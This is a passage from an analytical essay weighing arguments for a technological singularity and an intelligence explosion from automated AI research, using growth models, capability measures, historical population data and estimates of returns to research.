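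A simpler reply to Pigliucci and Chollet is that the argument requires only the ability to do AI research. You don't have to define intelligence to check whether a system has found a cheaper way to train a model. The trouble a brain would have in an octopus's body is also irrelevant, since an AI researcher works with code, papers and experimental results, and language models learn from an enormous amount of written human culture. Chollet is still right that a researcher depends on external resources, such as chips and data, and these could run short.

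However, this reply supports only an explosion in the ability to do AI research, and Good and Chalmers argued for much more. A system could become extraordinarily good at making training cheaper without becoming much better at medicine, law or running a factory.

### AI research speeds up but the economy does not

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which affect economic output. Broad capabilities benefit from better algorithms but aren't part of the feedback loop that improves them, so they don't appear in the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

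The effect on the economy then depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to broad capabilities, and on whether that share shrinks. In the made-up example below, AI research accelerates so that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes three quarters as long as the one before. In one case, every doubling improves broad capabilities by 10 per cent. In the other, the improvement halves with each doubling.

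| Doubling | Time taken | Yearly broad gain, 10% per doubling | Yearly broad gain, halving each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 9 months | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Third | 6.75 months | 17.8% | 4.4% |

AI research is equally fast in both cases, but the wider economy sees an acceleration in one and a slowdown in the other.

The second case could arise if AI surpassed humans at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data held it back in other practical work. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but they admit that their clean split is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and so have some effect on the economy. Progress might later spread to work that is harder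 to check.

### Three yardsticks

Three measures of AI progress come up again and again in this debate.

The research group Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one capability number for each model, rather like an IQ score. Each benchmark gets a number for difficulty, and the difference between the two numbers predicts the model's score on that benchmark through an S-shaped curve. In the simplest case, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50 per cent, a model one unit above it 73 per cent, and a model two units above it 88 per cent. A statistical fit finds the capability and difficulty numbers that best match all the results.

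The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 2.7 on the original scale and scores 150 on the present one. A model with a score of 150 is therefore not necessarily 20 per cent more capable than one with 125. Even treating two ten-point gaps as equal requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

To measure a model's time horizon, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks that take those people two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or could do any two-hour office job.

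Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies use it as a common measure under the name "perplexity", which expresses the same information in another form. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that prediction is equivalent to compression and that tracking how well models predict is key to understanding AI's progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 40 per cent. At any level of loss, a fall of 0.01 raises that probability by about 1 per cent of its value, but nobody knows in advance what that will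 enable a model to do.

Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls a drawback of using loss to set limits on AI. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's own overall capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

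Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress loss doesn't measure in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as for the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

### An acceleration on one scale can vanish on another

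Hutter's chess example shows how much the choice of scale can matter. If perfect play has a score of 1 and a program's score I rises steadily towards it, there is no explosion. If the score is reported as 1/(1 − I) instead, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the number goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play, even though the program and its games are the same. Hutter thinks the original scale gives the more plausible picture.

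Time horizons raise the same problem. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the horizon, which amounts to counting doublings and makes the steep curve nearly straight. A plot in minutes shows an acceleration even when the doubling time is constant.

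The measures also give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI found that its index began growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that growth in time horizons sped up by 40 per cent that October. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to later training and reasoning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures and found the bend in February 2026. Ord worries that the shape of this curve comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts that but agrees it is possible, since the test data were limited.

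The choice of capability scale matters less for the self-improvement loop itself. Suppose a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4 points to an index, and each point makes AI research 10 per cent more productive. Research then becomes about 46 per cent more productive. If someone redefines the index so that every point is half as large, the doubling adds 8 points worth about 4.9 per cent each, and the total is still 46 per cent. Stretching the scale unevenly doesn't change the total either. Whether algorithmic progress can sustain its own acceleration therefore doesn't depend on how intelligence is measured, although whether AI's capabilities are accelerating does.

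## The argument from accelerating history

Many measures of human progress have sped up over the centuries, and if they keep speeding up, change will eventually come too fast for anyone to follow. This argument for a singularity doesn't depend on machines designing better machines. It does require data that show an acceleration, and a reason to think that whatever caused it will continue.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

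In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many instructions per second $1,000, adjusted for inflation, bought on each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The growth rate was itself growing exponentially, which he called "double" exponential growth.

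Kurzweil explains this with two feedback loops. Engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, and in his equations this loop alone produces ordinary exponential growth. But as computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it. If spending grows exponentially too, knowledge of how to build computers accumulates ever faster and the doubling time shrinks. He assumes the growth in spending rather than deriving it.

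Growth of this kind never reaches infinity, because the formula has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil's fit gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045, when $1,000 would buy roughly 10²⁴ calculations per second. He accepted that matter and energy must limit computing at some point, though he didn't expect anyone to get near the limit this century.

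Kurzweil knew the objection that exponential growth runs out. He agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then levelling off. But integrated circuits were the fifth technology to sustain the trend, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and each had taken over as the last one levelled off. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

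He then extended the law to all technology, and to biological evolution before it, and estimated that the twenty-first century would see some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The computer data can't support either claim, because they cover only the speed and price of computing.

### More people, more ideas

Economics offers a clearer reason for history to accelerate. The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model with two assumptions:

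1. Better technology supports more people. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less, and population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which it stops growing. With plausible numbers, 1 per cent better technology supports about 3 per cent more people.
2. More people produce more ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. Doubling the population therefore doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves.

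Together these make the percentage growth of population proportional to population itself. If p is population and c is a constant, then

(dp/dt)/p = c·p, so dp/dt = c·p²

The solution is p = 1/(c(T − t)), a hyperbola that goes to infinity at date T. Kremer's data suggest that each extra billion people added roughly half a percentage point to yearly growth. At that rate, the population would take 200 years to grow from half a billion to one billion, and the next three doublings would take 100, 50 and 25 years. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 400 years.

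The model matches most of the record. Kremer's estimates start a million years ago, with 125,000 people and population growth of 0.0003 per cent a year. By 1800 there were 900 million people and growth was nearly 0.6 per cent. In the 1960s the population was over three billion and growing at 2 per cent. The oldest figures are very rough, since they come from archaeology and anthropology. But Kremer also found that, among societies that couldn't learn from each other's inventions, those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a single worldwide trend.

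Kremer's result also holds under a somewhat weaker version of the second assumption. If every invention added a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population growth would still rise with population, but less steeply.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers had found the same pattern a generation earlier. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula, where t is the year:

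N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fits world population to a fraction whose denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The formula therefore gives an infinite population on that date, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The three wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve, but "will be squeezed to death." Kremer presumes that they were joking about the date.

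Von Foerster and colleagues were serious about the mechanism. Animals mostly compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at dealing with nature. This is close to Kremer's idea, and his simple model gives an exponent of exactly 1, compared with the 0.99 that von Foerster's group found. Their formula had three adjustable numbers and covered nearly two thousand years with a typical error of only 7 per cent. They calculated that Napoleon could have used the population figures of his time to predict the date to within 30 years.

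The table compares the formula with actual population in billions, using Kremer's figures up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the population did. It peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula required 2.1 per cent by 1980 and 2.7 per cent by 1990. The population took longer to fall below the prediction because it had started above it. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still above the prediction in 1994. On the predicted doomsday, the population was about 8.3 billion.

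Kremer attributes the slowdown to his first assumption no longer holding. Populations can only grow so fast, and once technology improved faster than that, people became richer as well as more numerous. Richer people tend to have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and they spend longer in education. The slowdown therefore came from the wealth that the acceleration had produced, not from famine or overcrowding.

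### S-curves and milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis expects Kurzweil's trends to bend in the same way. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he points out that an S-curve looks just like an exponential early on. He calculates that the two differ by 15 per cent, enough to tell them apart, only when the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. At that point only about a sevenfold rise remains. Modis argues that Kurzweil's succession of new technologies will level off too, because a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve.

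Modis is right that exponential growth ends, but it is hard to say where. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold. The largest processor he mentions, from 2012, had about 3 billion, and by 2021 Apple was selling one with 57 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and Europe to level off, at least for a while, at 33 per cent of the population. It is now around 70 per cent.

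Modis also objects to the history that Kurzweil plots. Some of Kurzweil's charts use a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that Modis had compiled. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) explains that he measured the change each milestone brought by dividing its importance by the time until the next one. He couldn't measure importance, so he assumed that all 28 were equally important. The result then depends entirely on the spacing of the milestones, and anyone drawing up such a list is likely to remember more of the recent ones.

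An exponential curve fitted to the list predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. An S-curve fitted the past about equally well and predicted the next two for 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He saw no new milestones by 2021 and took this as support for the S-curve. Someone else might count the smartphone or deep learning, though, and there is no agreed way to decide what counts, so counting milestones seems too subjective to help either side much.

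### Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics leave less to taste. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what an economy should look like as it approaches a singularity. In his model, information technology improves quickly and can easily replace labour. Owners of capital, such as machines and software, gradually receive almost all income, and economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same. Nordhaus checked six signs of this, mostly in US data:

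| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising | no |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, slowly |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | no |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | yes, slowly |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | no |

Productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was much slower after about 1970. Even if the two positive trends continued, growth would take around a century to reach 20 per cent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity.

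Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a revised set of 12 indicators every month. The revision dropped the ratio of capital to output, because each unit of capital might produce more in an economy run by machines, which would lower the ratio. In July 2026 it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found nothing decisive overall. The strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which were rising long before the present AI boom. Growth in output and productivity was rated neutral.

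Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He told Fortune (2026) that AI investment was starting to pay off, though he also said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more doubtful. It compares the rise to 2009, when productivity went up because companies cut labour faster than output fell, whereas in the boom of the late 1990s output had accelerated.

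All these tests measure effects across a whole economy. If AI research suddenly sped up inside a few companies, national statistics would show it only after the results had spread. The tests are therefore better for ruling out a singularity already under way than for giving early warning of one.

### Could AI replace the missing people?

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth "cancelled" the singularity. The world kept getting richer, but wealth no longer produced more researchers at the old rate. AI could restore the link, because a company can buy chips and run artificial researchers on them. Ord describes how some recent growth models formalise this by replacing population in Kremer's model with AI labour. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) emphasises that society can keep increasing the number of computers per person, but not the number of human brains per person.

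The reply assumes that AI can do all the essential work. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers AI that beats people at every economically valuable task. If people still had to do some part that machines couldn't replace, adding computers would not be enough to sustain growth. The reply also depends on a continuing supply of chips and energy, and AI labour must grow at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find.

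If the historical argument relies on AI to restart the acceleration, it is also no longer independent of the claim about machines improving machines. Kremer's record covers what happened when more people had more ideas, and it contains no example of machines taking their place.

### Predictions with dates

Kurzweil's best-known dates, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), are 2029 for AI that can do everything a person can and 2045 for the singularity. Neither date has arrived, but several other predictions can already be checked, at least in part.

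| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | superhuman intelligence no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | first half right, second half open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | singularity by 2021 | wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 of computing equals a human brain around 2023 | about 100 times too little computing |
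| Kurzweil, 2001 | US economic growth above 3.5% a year | true in two years from 2002 to 2024 |

*Halfway to the Singularity* compares Kurzweil's hardware forecast with his own later data and finds a hundredfold shortfall, which is between six and seven doublings. At the pace he expected for the 2020s, that is a delay of about six years. If doubling takes two years, the delay is thirteen years and the gap keeps widening. *Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that $1,000 will likely buy 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most, while Kurzweil's formula gives 10²⁴.

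Kurzweil did better at predicting what computers would be able to do. In 2001 he expected them to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and then to work through all the world's literature. Language models do something very like this, and they arrived at most a few years late. They did so even though a dollar bought much less computing than he had forecast, so his hardware curve can't fully explain why he came close.

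Kurzweil's economic forecast has fared worst. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) found that US growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil left the forecast out of later versions of the essay. In a 2024 book he argued that official figures miss most of the value of free digital services, and that they count a smartphone as a few hundred dollars although it far outperforms a computer that cost MIT $3.1 million in 1963. This argument has some merit, but Nordhaus looked for a surge of uncounted productivity and didn't find one.

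## Whether improvements become too hard to find

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on each generation of machines finding another worthwhile improvement. The easy improvements are usually found first, so later machines face harder problems, and their greater research ability may or may not make up for this. Most serious disagreement about the singularity is about which of these two effects is stronger.

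### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the two effects as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the machine, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the machine does its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. Whether its progress speeds up then depends on how recalcitrance changes as the machine improves.

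| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Yearly gain becomes | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 4 times as large | hyperbolic |
| stays the same | 2 times as large | exponential |
| doubles | no larger | linear |

Bostrom used the first row to derive an explosion. He supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software, while people put in constant effort. Each doubling then adds twice as many units as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance halves. If the machine then adds its own effort, equal at first to the human effort, capacity follows his hyperbolic curve and goes to infinity after 18 months.

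Thorstad replies that neither assumption fits the record. To show that effort was not constant, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found in 2020 that the semiconductor industry needed eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. He adds that the intelligence of computers did not double every time the number of transistors did. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

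This conclusion depends mostly on the point about intelligence. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, while Thorstad's figure is for effort per doubling. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years. Eighteen times the effort therefore produced yearly gains three million times as large, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom's claim still holds almost entirely for chips after the correction. It fails for intelligence if, as seems likely, computers did not become three million times more intelligent over that period.

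Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The first brain emulation would be easy to improve in many ways, and a system could read far more text and run on better hardware. Thorstad finds all of these plausible but sees no reason why the gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold in general reasoning and start to improve itself. Thorstad answers that Bostrom is restating the hope behind the singularity hypothesis without adding evidence for it.

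### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad offers five reasons to doubt that the growth would be fast and sustained. The claim is extraordinary, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical limits constrain growth, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. He thinks these reasons put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a singularity, but not that they make one impossible.

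By "extraordinary" he means that a claim is improbable before considering the evidence for it. That seems fair for the demanding version he attacks, but less fair for a shorter burst of progress. Rapid exponential growth has also been normal in computing for decades. The unusual part of the prediction is that the growth rate would keep rising, and that part needs strong evidence.

His most important reason is that ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are in shallow water and bite at anything, but the ones that remain are deeper and warier. He gives figures from three fields:

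| Field | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 times the research effort for the same pace |
| New drugs | 1950s–2000s | from over 40 approvals per billion dollars of research to less than one |
| Crops in developed countries | 1971–1991 | research spending up over 60%, growth in yields down 15% |

Stricter safety rules probably explain some of the fall in drug approvals, but nothing similar applies to chips. Thorstad adds that the problem would not go away if AI took over the research, because the ideas left to find would be the same. He allows one exception, which is that human researchers have to spend ever longer learning what others have found, while AI can absorb a large body of knowledge much more easily.

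Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar argument about intelligence. He argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, and he called this the "complexity brake". The summary quoted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* cites patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900, as support. Patent counts are weak evidence, because a patent on a new kind of fence counts as much as one on the transistor. Allen's argument applies best to projects that depend on understanding intelligence. Developers have improved language models enormously without understanding them very well, though each improvement might still take more work than the last.

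In discussing bottlenecks, Thorstad uses a calculation from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and one tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but the limit depends on the size of the slow part. If the slow part is one hundredth of the process, the limit is a hundredfold. Scarce computing power for experiments is the most obvious candidate for the slow part.

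He also suspects that algorithms may not have much room left to improve, since computer scientists have worked on search and neural networks for a very long time. Recent progress counts against this, because even after decades of work on neural networks, the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019.

The physical limits he describes mostly concern hardware. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes them overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. An explosion that relied on better software alone could avoid these problems for a while. Software on a given set of chips must also have a limit, but that limit need not be near the human level. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that developers will probably train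 the first fully automated AI researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while a person grows up. If so, it should be possible to make training much more efficient.

Lastly, Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. This result depends partly on how performance is measured. Chess players are rated in Elo points, and an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear gains in Elo mean exponential growth in those odds.

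His point about transistors is harder to answer. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. This counts heavily against a thousandfold rise in intelligence, but less against an acceleration in AI research, which could come from more AI researchers instead of cleverer ones.

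### A model of the race

Forethought illustrates the feedback loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers.

If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though the number of researchers grows.

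Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then last two months, one and a half months and a little over one month, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

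Economists use a more general model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Ord sets out how it applies to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, L the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) a constant for how productive each researcher is. Then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the duplicated work and coordination that come with adding researchers. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52 per cent faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

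With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth fade. Industries have avoided this by hiring more researchers. When AI does the research, better software does the hiring. The amount of labour is now compute times efficiency, L = C × A, and putting that into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Hold compute fixed. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves, and if β is larger it falls. The usual way to express this is a single number, the returns to research:

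r = λ / β

When both research effort and efficiency grow steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent more time than the last.

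| Doublings completed | Efficiency compared with the start | Years taken, r = 1.2 | Years taken, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 11.2 | 63.9 |

The first case reaches infinity after just under 15 years if nothing intervenes, and the second never does. But the two are hard to tell apart at first, because they differ by about nine weeks after two doublings. Working out which case applies from the speed of progress alone would require waiting several years or measuring efficiency much more precisely than anyone does now.

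The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.2, each doubling would take 11 per cent less time than the last, instead of 7 per cent less.

Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the elasticity that determines whether acceleration sustains itself. It is 1.1 and 0.85 in the two cases above. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but their values are not otherwise comparable. An r of 1.2 in Ord's sense would be a faster acceleration than the one in the table.

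Some researchers have made the condition stricter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates one r for efficiency and another for the share of research tasks that AI can do, and both have to be above 1. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), even a high r would not be enough if extra labour could not make up for scarce compute. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as knowledge grew.

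### What the estimates of r show

You can estimate r before AI takes over research, because the same equation describes human research. If progress has been fairly steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of doing this and applies them to several kinds of software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes these results to imply an r of about 1.25 for software in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) is more cautious, saying that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence is not conclusive.

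Forethought collected estimates for separate fields, most of them from Epoch AI, where Erdil and his colleagues worked.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

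All but one of the estimates are above 1, but they are much less certain than they look in the table. For image recognition, the field Forethought considers most relevant, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a clear fizzle and a rapid explosion.

Research effort is the hardest part to measure. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a 28 per cent yearly rise in efficiency by a 7 per cent yearly rise in effort, which gives an r of 4. The 7 per cent comes from the number of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but most programmers don't invent algorithms. If effort actually grew by 14 per cent a year, r would be 2, and if it grew by 30 per cent, r would be slightly below 1. Forethought says to treat this estimate with great caution.

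Counting only people also leaves out computing power, which grew every year for researchers in all these fields. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments this allowed. Cunningham and colleagues count growth in experimental compute as well as in staff, and estimate the return to research at about 1.

Another limitation is that Epoch AI's image recognition figure measures the computing power needed to train a model, while the feedback loop depends on the computing power needed to run one, which limits how many AI researchers a company can use. The two have often fallen together, but one can fall without the other.

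Forethought adjusts the estimates for these and other gaps. Better prompting, fine-tuning and similar methods add to the gains from better training, and might up to double r. Improvements in what AI can do, as opposed to what it costs, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware was growing in all the fields in the table, whereas the explosion it considers would have to happen with a fixed amount.

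The last adjustment is large for a good reason. Each time hardware grew, researchers could look for algorithms that only work at the new scale, where nobody had found the easy ones yet. With fixed hardware, they would have no new scales to explore, and ideas might run out faster than the historical figures suggest. But all the adjustments are informed guesses, not measurements, and each is about as large as the gap between a result that implies an explosion and one that implies progress would fizzle out. Forethought concludes that an explosion from software alone is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way.

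Newer figures are a little higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else held progress back, AI research would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates come from Anson Ho, one of Erdil's co-authors in 2024, and Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis, is among Chan's co-authors. The evidence therefore comes from a small group of researchers who share methods and some data, so the agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

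### Harder ideas, more researchers

Thorstad argues that even slightly diminishing returns have a very large effect when they compound over many rounds of self-improvement. He is right about the compounding, but the number of researchers compounds as well. In the case with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, after twenty doublings of efficiency, ideas are so much harder to find that the original staff would make progress about 1,000 times more slowly than at the start. However, the million-fold increase in AI labour speeds progress up about 4,000 times, so overall progress is about four times as fast as at the start.

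If β is 0.75, the same million-fold increase in labour still speeds up progress 4,000 times, but the harder ideas slow it down about 33,000 times, so it ends up eight times slower than at the start. Refuting an explosion therefore requires showing that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI labour does, not just that it grows.

Bloom's figures for chips, which sceptics often cite, imply an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. Forethought mentions similar estimates by Davidson, about 7 for computer hardware over the long run and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both may be too high. Chips improved much faster than research effort grew, even though the research had steeply diminishing returns. There was no explosion because people did the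 research, not the improved chips, and the number of researchers grew slowly.

The feedback loop can also extend beyond software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled several research sectors that help one another and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In a simple simulation, they automated all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth reached a singularity within six years. The model includes diminishing returns, but the feedback loops between sectors overcame them.

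The value of r need not stay constant, and Forethought accepts that it must eventually fall to zero, when software is as good as it can be on the available chips. Thorstad's complaint that Chalmers generalised from a single moment in the history of computing applies here too. The data on AI cover a decade or so, and anyone who uses them to predict a million-fold improvement, or about twenty doublings, is assuming that those doublings will be like the few researchers have observed.

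A short acceleration needs much less, since r would only have to stay above 1 for a few doublings. Progress could be fast for a while even with r below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes about thirty times more efficient in under a year.

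*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* examines the recent criticism by philosophers and reaches a conclusion that fits these numbers. It finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do by enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments are strong against an explosion through many orders of magnitude, but they do little to exclude a thirtyfold improvement in a year.

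### Dividing up the work

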